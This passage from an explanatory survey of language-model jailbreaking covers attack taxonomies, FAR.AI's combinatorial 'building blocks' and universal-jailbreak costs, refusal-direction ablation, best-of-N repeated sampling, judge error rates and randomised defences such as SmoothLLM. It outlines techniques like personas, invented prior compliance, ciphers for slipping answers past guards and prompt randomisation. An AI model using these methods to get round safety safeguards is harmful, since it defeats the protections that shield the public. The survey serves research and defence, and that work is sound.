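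The classifications also differ on whether an attack can belong to several groups. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 1,364 conversations in which 48 students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. Most conversations got more than one label, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for what the researchers call data poisoning, which here means planting false premises or bad examples in the conversation. Requests with no particular technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. A successful conversation counts towards every family it used, so these rates don't show how well each technique worked by itself.

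Maple and colleagues assign every attack to one mechanism, which makes the results easier to compare but hides attacks that combine mechanisms. In their test, role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Wrappers and schemas, in which the attacker asks for the answer inside a fixed structure, did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules and two kinds of small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

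These averages come from an unreliable judge. On a set of human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have flagged safe answers that often in the benchmark, because then even perfectly safe models would have scored 37.9%, more than any category did. Its error rate must therefore depend on the kind of answer, and this may explain some of the gap between role-play and encoding. MLCommons has also withheld each model's results by category until it can give margins of error, so outsiders can't use the benchmark to check whether models rank alike.

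### FAR.AI's building blocks

Timm and colleagues treat a jailbreak as an assembly of parts. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from published papers, code repositories, forums and social media, and sorted them by their role in the prompt:

- 23 core strategies carry the request itself. One presents an invented technical handbook with a gap for the model to fill. In the bookshop, it could be a guide to detective fiction with the last line of one entry missing.
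- 21 augmentations strengthen the attack without containing the request, for example by giving the chatbot a persona or inventing earlier exchanges in which it complied.
- 17 transforms change the form of the content, such as by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the first answer, such as a request for more detail.

The 21 augmentations alone allow about two million combinations, since an attacker can include or leave out each one. Including the other parts, with at most one transform per prompt, brings the total to over 10⁸ valid combinations. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transform because models often can't read a prompt that has gone through several.

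They tested 1,500 combinations on each model. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand. Both sets used the 23 core strategies about equally often. The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each.

Timm and colleagues tested combinations in three stages because trying every combination on every request would have cost too much. Within a domain, a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24 new ones, and finally 54 of the full 72. Only combinations that passed this last threshold of 75% counted as universal jailbreaks. An answer was a success if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. Checked against 600 human labels, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of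 failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Expert, out of 500 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
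| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46.2% and 1.8%. The expert chose from the same parts as the program but knew which to leave out. The parts the expert favoured most, relative to the program, all raised the success rate, while some parts the expert avoided had almost no effect or lowered it.

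In the technical report, neither the random nor the expert combinations included a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, so the $58 figure for that model is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains. This is narrower than the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes the $58 attack as drawing out harmful information in every domain.

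The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

### How many different jailbreaks did FAR.AI find?

The 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 aren't 385 separate techniques, because many share most of their parts. Timm and colleagues allow for this in a second estimate of cost, which describes an attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak. They measure the overlap between two combinations, u and v, as

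ρ(u, v) = the number of parts in both ÷ the number of parts in either

after leaving out any parts that every combination uses. If two jailbreaks share three parts and each has one of its own, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Each jailbreak v also gets a weight w(v), the estimated chance that it would pass the attacker's own tests. The effective number of different jailbreaks is

N = (Σ w(v))² ÷ Σ w(u) w(v) ρ(u, v)

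where the lower sum covers every pair, including each jailbreak paired with itself. For ten equally good jailbreaks that overlap by 0.6 with one another, N is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Ten with nothing in common would count as ten.

The model with ten different jailbreaks is more exposed, since an attacker searching at random will find one sooner. By this second estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges leave out biology, where random search found none. Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in cyber by average cost, at $24, but cyber was the most expensive of the four domains by the second estimate. Overlap between the successful cyber jailbreaks may partly explain this, but the second estimate also includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

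Counting the parts that two jailbreaks share measures their similarity only roughly. Two core strategies that both present an unfinished document count as different parts, even if they exploit the same weakness. Two jailbreaks may also share a persona and an encoding but work because of the one part that differs.

Experienced attackers also combine techniques against deployed safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from such attackers, and some of these jailbreaks combine several strategies. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. An attacker facing a separate guard may need a cipher to get the answer past it and another technique to persuade the model to write the answer. Encoding did poorly in the tests by Giarrusso and colleagues and by Maple and colleagues, but the models in those tests had no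 separate guard to get past.

Adding techniques doesn't always help. The most effective pair in Giarrusso and colleagues' data combined a dictated opening with a mixture of legitimate and harmful goals. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), about the same as the 31.1% rate for all combined attacks that included a dictated opening.

### What the zeros and the 0.93 correlation mean

No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that a developer can defend against many techniques at once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that every weakness in the other models belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, rather than to one patch. They recommend screening requests, reasoning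 and answers separately.

The zeros also don't rule out jailbreaks that nobody has found. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. Out of 10⁸ combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain wouldn't count as a success, although it might still be useful to an attacker.

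FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to the target's answers, including GCG and similar searches, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Such attacks can succeed on models that resist fixed prompts. In Franco's tests, for example, the adaptive attack TAP got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. This 5% rate is consistent with FAR.AI's result, since an attack can work on a few requests without being universal.

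Timm and colleagues found one pattern that suggests different jailbreaks exploit a common weakness. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they ranked the ten pairs of model and domain by how often the random combinations succeeded, then by how often the expert's did. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

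This shows that the gaps were in the same places for both sets, but it is weaker evidence about whether different techniques exploit the same gap. Both sets used the same 67 parts and the same mix of core strategies. Each success rate is also an average over hundreds of combinations, so differences between techniques could cancel out. If Grok's safeguards cover biology well and chemistry poorly, any broad mixture of attacks will do better on chemistry. A stronger test would rank the ten pairs separately for each core strategy. Timm and colleagues found that some individual techniques raised the success rate in almost every domain on both models, while others helped only in some cases.

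Grok's developer seems to have used another kind of patch, one that blocks all the tested techniques in biology without making the model harder to jailbreak in general. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### A common weakness inside the model

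The best argument for a common weakness comes from research on how models refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, an attacker only has to get past those tokens. This would explain why suffixes, dictated openings and text that the attacker writes into the answer can all work on the same model. The later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which researchers supplied the opening, fits this view.

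However, some jailbreaks can succeed despite a refusal at the start, as Franco found with persuasion on Fable 5.1. A weakness in the first few tokens can't fully explain these jailbreaks.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism of refusal in 13 open chat models, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model's internal activity at a given point is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in space. The researchers averaged this activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, r, scaled to a length of 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h while the model was running:

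h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here h · r measures how far the activity points along r. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

This means that many different prompts could succeed by weakening the same signal, though not necessarily that they all do. Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, but refusal can also fail for other reasons. In Ball and colleagues' study of suffixes, shifts in other directions mattered too.

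Maple and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for a shared weakness. Without an attack, requests about violent crime got unsafe answers 1.56% of the time, and requests for sexual content 20.31% of the time. Under attack, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%, and the rates for all eleven topics fell between 14.78% and 22.66%. Whatever made the models more careful about violent crime seems to have made little difference under attack. The judge may have contributed to this, because wrongly flagging safe answers as unsafe would also raise low rates.

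### Do different jailbreaks leave the same trace?

Xu and colleagues compared the internal activity that successful prompts from different attacks produce. In an early layer of the network, each attack's prompts formed a separate cluster. In a deep layer, close to where the model chooses its next token, prompts from all the attacks shared a region away from harmless prompts. The activity of successful and failed prompts diverged sharply near the end of the network for PAIR and ciphers, but gradually from the middle layers on for translated requests.

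The common region may represent harmful subject matter rather than a jailbroken state, because all the prompts in it are harmful requests and they were compared only with harmless ones. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to include harmful requests that the model refused.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that accept images as well as text. Activity during successful jailbreaks occupied a different region from activity during both harmless and refused requests. In one respect it resembled the activity for refused requests, which suggests that the models still recognised the harm. Many of the harmful answers also included safety warnings. These models therefore seem to have failed after recognising the harm, although the finding may not apply to an encoded question in a text-only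 chatbot.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts separated clearly inside several models. They used this separation to choose which layers to skip while a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training answered. Skipping these layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the answers to 94% of harmless prompts intact.

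However, the separation also appeared in models without safety training, such as GPT-J. These models had no refusal to overcome, so the pattern must partly reflect what jailbreak prompts look like. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt separate doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

A more direct test is to train a detector on all but one type of jailbreak and see whether it recognises the type left out. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) did this with BERT, a small language model that reads the text of the prompt. The detector was nearly perfect on three types of privilege escalation, in which the user claims special authority or tells the model that it is in an unrestricted mode, but the other two types were still in the training data each time. The detector was less likely to catch strategies that were more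 distinct from the rest.

*BASIS* (2026) ran a similar test on prompt injection, using detectors that read the internal activity of Qwen3-8B. Detectors trained on one of six types of injection also recognised the other five, with a log-loss of about 0.15 to 0.27, which roughly corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of 76% to 86%. A detector trained on all six types had a log-loss of 0.03 to 0.04, or about 96% to 97%. The six types evidently produce related patterns of activity, but training on all of them still improves detection. All six place instructions in text that the model should treat as data, so they may have more in common than a typical set of jailbreaks.

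Detectors also miss different attacks depending on what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared detectors that read a model's internal activity with detectors that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the errors of one detector of each kind were more independent than the errors of two text detectors, so combining the two kinds gave better protection. If every jailbreak produced the same clear signal inside the model, a detector that read internal activity should gain little from a second detector.

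### What a family of jailbreaks can be

All jailbreaks aim to get a restricted answer that responds to the request. Many may also share a late step, in which the signal to refuse is too weak to stop the answer. But they reach that step in different ways. A question in Base64 may get through because the chatbot never learned to refuse requests written that way. The customer's excuse gives the chatbot a reason to help, and the conversation about clues makes the final request look like ordinary literary discussion.

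For a developer, the most practical definition of a family is a group of attacks where a defence that has learned from some also stops the others. By this definition, the three types of privilege escalation are one family for the BERT detector. Single-turn attacks and Crescendo belong to different families for the classifiers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single exchanges, because those classifiers missed more of the harm at the end of a conversation.

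By this definition, which jailbreaks belong to the same family depends on the defence. For a guard that checks the bookshop chatbot's answers for the murderer's name, the excuse, the suffix and the conversation about clues are one family. Getting the answer in Base64 belongs to a different family until the guard can decode it.

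## Why does random variation in a model's answers make defence harder?

Even if a guard classifier or a round of safety training stops a whole family of jailbreaks most of the time, a chatbot that refuses a question once may answer it on the next try. Suppose the bookshop chatbot names the murderer in 1 of every 100 answers to the plain question. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but a customer who asks 100 times will probably get the name.

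### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same message should always get the same answer. Answers can still differ because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice would leave 1.00, but adding the two small numbers together first would give 1.01. A server that handles several customers' messages in one batch may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The tiny differences that result can change which of two nearly tied tokens the program picks, and the answers diverge from there.

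Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this variation in *The Great Pretender* by sending each of 20 prompts ten times to each of two Anthropic models at a temperature of zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the prompts were harmless, so the test doesn't show how often such differences turn a refusal into a forbidden answer.

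A company may also update the model, edit the system prompt or retrain a guard without telling users. A jailbreak that worked yesterday may then fail because of that change rather than by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out closed models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice.

A language model used as a judge adds further variation, because it can give different verdicts on the same answer if its own temperature is above zero.

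### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
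| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is an improvement, but it may make little difference to an attacker who can automate them.

The formula is correct for the share of requests an attacker can break only if every request has the same p. If half the requests have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request will break 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% of all requests. No number of attempts will take the total above 50%. When requests differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overstates the total, because many of the extra attempts go to requests the attacker has already broken or will never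 break.

A tester can use the same arithmetic to interpret a run of failed attempts. Suppose 300 independent attempts at one request all fail. The largest success chance p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only success chances above about 1%. If the true chance is just under that, a customer who makes 100 attempts still has a more than 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

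A test that tries each request only once, even across many requests, can't distinguish a chatbot that answers every request 1% of the time from one that always answers 1 request in 100 and always refuses the rest.

All of this assumes that the attempts are separate chances. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts differ only if the prompt, the target model or its defence involves some randomness. It recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main tests the result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt produced a new answer. This check detects simple repetition, but it can miss a chatbot that words the same firm refusal in 100 different ways.

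### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly sends the target model the same request with new random changes, such as shuffling letters within words or capitalising some letters, while keeping it readable. Unlike PAIR, it doesn't use failed attempts to choose the next changes. A judge checks each answer, and the program stops when an attempt succeeds or it has made N attempts.

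They tried this on 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, at a temperature of 1, and checked every apparent success by hand. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded on three of the models. The last column shows how often, on average, a successful prompt worked again across 100 repeats.

| Model | Unchanged request, 500 attempts | Random changes, 500 attempts | Random changes, 10,000 attempts | Successful prompt works again |
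|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 19% | 68% | 78% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | About 3% | 56% | 89% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 7% | 24% | 50% | 14.9% |

A single unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 attempts per request, GPT-4o could be jailbroken on about half the requests, for a total cost of $9. All these models are from 2024, so the figures don't show how current ones would do.

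The random changes helped, but Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which changes worked for which requests. They concluded that the changes work mainly by making the model's answers more varied. This would explain why the attack still worked at a temperature of zero, although its success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer can remove most of the randomness from a chatbot's answers by setting the temperature to zero, but an attacker can reintroduce it by varying the prompt.

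Some requests were consistently harder than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts they took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The equal-p formula therefore predicts results for the whole set poorly, and researchers have looked for better ways to predict how success grows with the number of attempts.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the remaining gap to 100% success by about the same factor. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate for text prompts after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a curve can arise. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, by the same factor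 with each new attempt. The average over all requests shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and only the hard ones remain. If enough requests have a success chance close to zero on each attempt, the average follows a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to forecast from a small test. They assume that success chances vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From n attempts per request they estimate a number α, which is small when many requests are very hard, and then calculate

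share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast success rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 80%. In tests of this method, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than the beta distribution implies, so the exponent rises as the attempts accumulate. A forecast that keeps it fixed would then underestimate an attacker with a very large budget. The model also separates luck in the wording from luck in the answer. With T for the temperature, the chance that one answer is harmful is

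p = exp(−b − h/T)

where b measures how strongly the model resists the request and h is an obstacle whose height depends on the random changes to the prompt. If b is 2 and h is 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance from 5.0% to 1.8%. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 changed prompts per request and successfully predicted results for 10,000, as well as results at other temperatures. However, the tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary customer can't do.

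### Asking the same question 100 times

To test repetition without any jailbreak, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. The temperature was 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. With one answer per request, none of their three judges had counted a success, but 50 trials without a success are still compatible with an average success chance of almost 6%.

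With 100 answers per request, the judge that looks for stock refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests. A trained classifier counted 80%, and the stricter language-model judge counted 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and, using informal criteria, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the answers that contained no refusal were incoherent text with a few words from the request. So about half of the first judge's successes came from how it counts, but the rest suggest that a model can refuse every request once and still answer many of them when asked repeatedly.

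Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also found that one answer per prompt understates how often a model can be jailbroken. They suggest that about three answers reveal most of the harmful behaviour that a tester can observe in practice. But they tested very small models and took at most five answers per prompt, so they would usually have missed rare failures. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, three attempts have only about a 3% chance of producing a success.

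### Judges make mistakes that add up

The formula for repeated attempts applies to the judge's errors too. Suppose the bookshop chatbot never reveals an ending, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 100 attempts at each novel, the measured success rate will be about 63%, although the true rate is zero.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and had people label them. The labellers judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. They were told to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, so the definition of harm doesn't explain the gap. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other automated judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. These were unusually hard cases, because the sample left out every answer that the first judge had considered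 safe, including the many plain refusals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors especially favour best-of-N attacks, because the judge has so many answers to misclassify. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing the flagged answers themselves. For tests without such a review, the paper suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. A rate of 80% would become 40% if people confirmed half of them. This may correct too much when a request has several flagged answers, since the attack succeeds if even one of them is really harmful. The paper also recommends collecting more than one flagged answer per request.

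A better judge would reduce the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that jailbreak studies use different criteria for success, such as whether the model avoided refusing, whether the text is harmful and whether it breaches a company's policy. Their judge first removes anything irrelevant to the original request, then checks whether the rest answers it completely. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 answers that contained no obvious refusal. Even a 3% error rate would produce many wrong judgements when an attack collects thousands of answers.

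Monteuuis and colleagues studied judges that give inconsistent verdicts. They ran best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo against five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Normally, an attack counts as successful after one harmful verdict. When they required ten in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. In one setup, PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop in success rate came entirely from random variation in the judge's verdicts, not from jailbreak prompts failing on later attempts. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same success rates as requiring one. Suppose the judge always flags seven of ten answers as harmful and flags each of the other three, which are borderline, half the time. With one verdict per answer, the average success rate is 85%. If all ten verdicts must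 flag an answer, each borderline answer has only about a 0.1% chance of counting as a success, so the rate falls to about 70%.

The exact figures are uncertain because the test set may have been small. The discussion of the results mentions ten prompts, in which case one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points, but an appendix gives the number as 1,000. Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct, because a judge that misjudges an answer will then do so every time.

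### Testing a chatbot that varies

A developer can't dismiss a reported jailbreak because the model refuses it once. On GPT-4o, prompts that had succeeded in Hughes and colleagues' tests worked again about 24% of the time. A prompt with that success rate has about a one in four chance of failing five times in a row, and the developer needs 11 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. It helps if the report gives the whole conversation, the date and the settings. It also helps to know the number of failed attempts, because one success in three attempts is a very different finding from one in 3,000.

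Confirming a fix takes more attempts than confirming the problem. Suppose a prompt used to get the murderer's name a quarter of the time, and after the fix the chatbot refuses it 20 times in a row. If the fix had done nothing, this would happen only 0.3% of the time, so it has probably helped. But 20 refusals in a row are still compatible with the prompt succeeding up to 14% of the time.

Anthropic said that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was an independent draw, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a classifier may return the same result for the same message, in which case the attacker has to keep rewording the request instead of repeating it.

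Which of two models looks safer can depend on the number of attempts. One chatbot might always reveal the endings of the same 5% of novels and never any others, while another has a 1% chance of revealing any novel's ending on each attempt. With one attempt per novel, the first looks five times worse. After 100 attempts per novel, the first has still revealed only 5% of the endings, while the second has revealed about 63%.

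Which of two attacks works better can also depend on how many attempts each gets. Feng and colleagues tested random text changes and prompts written by a specially trained attacker model against GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes did worse with one attempt but better by the 15th. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna between rewording the request and the layers-of-fiction attack. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could collect up to 25 answers and the layers-of-fiction attack only one. When each could collect at most five, rewording had the lower rate, 16% to 66%, though it also had fewer starting points.

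A release test therefore needs to state how many attempts it allows an attacker. The developer might allow 100 and require that the attacker's chance of succeeding on a given request be at most 5%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this means (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.95 for k attempts. If n trials all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05. Combining the two gives n = k × log 0.05 / log 0.95, or about 58 × k. To show with 95% confidence that one request meets the limit for 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,800 trials with no successes, and a full test has many requests.

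Forecasts like those of Feng and colleagues can reduce the testing needed, but they require some successes to work from. Testers can also reuse stored answers to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed in fewer attempts. If 2 of 100 stored answers are harmful, the chance that a random ten include at least one of them is 19%, and the same calculation works for any sample size up to 100. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses this method to compare attacks at different numbers of attempts without running them again.

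Gray Swan published a success rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51%. The real chance could be much lower if a few requests or prompts account for most of the successes.

### When chance works against the attacker

Random variation also makes attacks unreliable. Someone who pays for a jailbreak prompt that works 15% of the time may decide it's a fraud. A task that needs five good answers in a row, each with a 25% chance, succeeds about once in 1,000 runs. But an attacker who can repeat each step until it works needs only about four attempts for each, or 20 in total.

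Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognise a good answer. The bookshop customer hasn't read the novel, so they can't tell the right name from a wrong one. If the chatbot names the gardener on one attempt and the doctor on another, more attempts may only confuse them further. For some dangerous requests, the attacker would have to try the answers to find out which is right.

Some attackers also can't repeat an attempt at will. Someone who hides an instruction in a book review gets one chance with each customer who asks for a recommendation, but may get thousands of chances if the review stays on the site for a month.

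### SmoothLLM

Defenders can add randomness of their own. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted it to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix found by GCG usually stops it from working.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the user's message and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbroken. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the safe answers.

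Let a be the chance that a changed copy gets a safe answer. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies do, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If a is 80%, a vote over ten copies raises the chance of a safe answer to 99.4%. But if a is 40%, the vote lowers it to 37%. Voting strengthens whichever result is already more common, so it helps only when the random changes usually break the attack.

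Random changes to the prompt usually stopped GCG. When the defence used more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. With one kind of random change, even two copies cut it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. An ordinary sentence, such as the bookshop customer's excuse that they read the book years ago, is still readable to the chatbot after a few letters change.

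The defence also makes the chatbot slower, because ten copies require ten answers, and less accurate, because the typing errors make ordinary questions harder. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On another benchmark, Robey and colleagues avoided the loss by answering the original message whenever the vote came out safe. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that preserve the message's meaning instead of scrambling its letters.

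SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee relies on Robey and colleagues' assumption that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, but a jailbreak doesn't have to be that fragile. The certificate for images needs no such assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attacks weaken gradually as more characters change. In one of their fitted curves, a suffix still works about 10% of the time after ten changes, and the rate levels off at around 4%. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack has at most a small probability of success after k changes. In their example, k is 6 and the probability is at most 5%, and ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

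The developer has to estimate that small number from known attacks on a particular model, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. The 95% figure applies to a single message. If SmoothLLM draws new random changes every time, a customer who sends the same message 100 times gets 100 votes. If each vote has a 5% chance of letting the jailbreak through, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%.

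### How attackers average away randomness

Randomised defences of classifiers have had the same problem. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposed randomising both the training and the use of spam filters and intrusion detectors to make it harder for attackers to learn what the classifier looks for. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who responds to such a defence by submitting each test input several times and ignoring any that get inconsistent labels. This raised the attack's success by 16.7%.

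With white-box access, an attacker can average the gradients instead. Let r₁, …, rₙ be n random draws of the noise or transformation that the defence uses. In place of one misleading gradient, the attacker follows

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y; rᵢ)

An attacker can average the directions computed from n random draws. Any single direction may be poor, but independent errors tend to cancel, and their typical size in the average shrinks with the square root of n. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise to a tenth and leaves the direction that fools the classifier on most draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to break random defences of image classifiers.

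*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that a random classifier can be worse than a fixed one. Suppose a random spam filter catches the watch advertisement 90% of the time. If the seller sends the same email 20 times, the filter has only a 12% chance of catching every copy. A fixed filter that catches 90% of all such advertisements gives the same result each time it sees the same email, so resending a blocked one gains nothing. Lucas and colleagues call the effect of repeated attempts on a random filter the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

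Three random defences were made predictable by using the same noise for every input, to test whether randomness helped. Randomised smoothing was just as robust with about five or more fixed noise patterns, so its robustness comes from combining several noisy copies of the input rather than from choosing new noise each time. A second defence was also almost unchanged. The third, which cleans images with an image generator, dropped from 88% robust accuracy to 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored its accuracy. Randomness therefore helped the third defence, but only a little was needed.

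SmoothLLM could use the same remedy by always making the same changes to a given message. A customer who sent the message again would then get the same vote, but could still get a new vote by changing one letter, as in best-of-N.

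## Which defences work, and how well do they hold?

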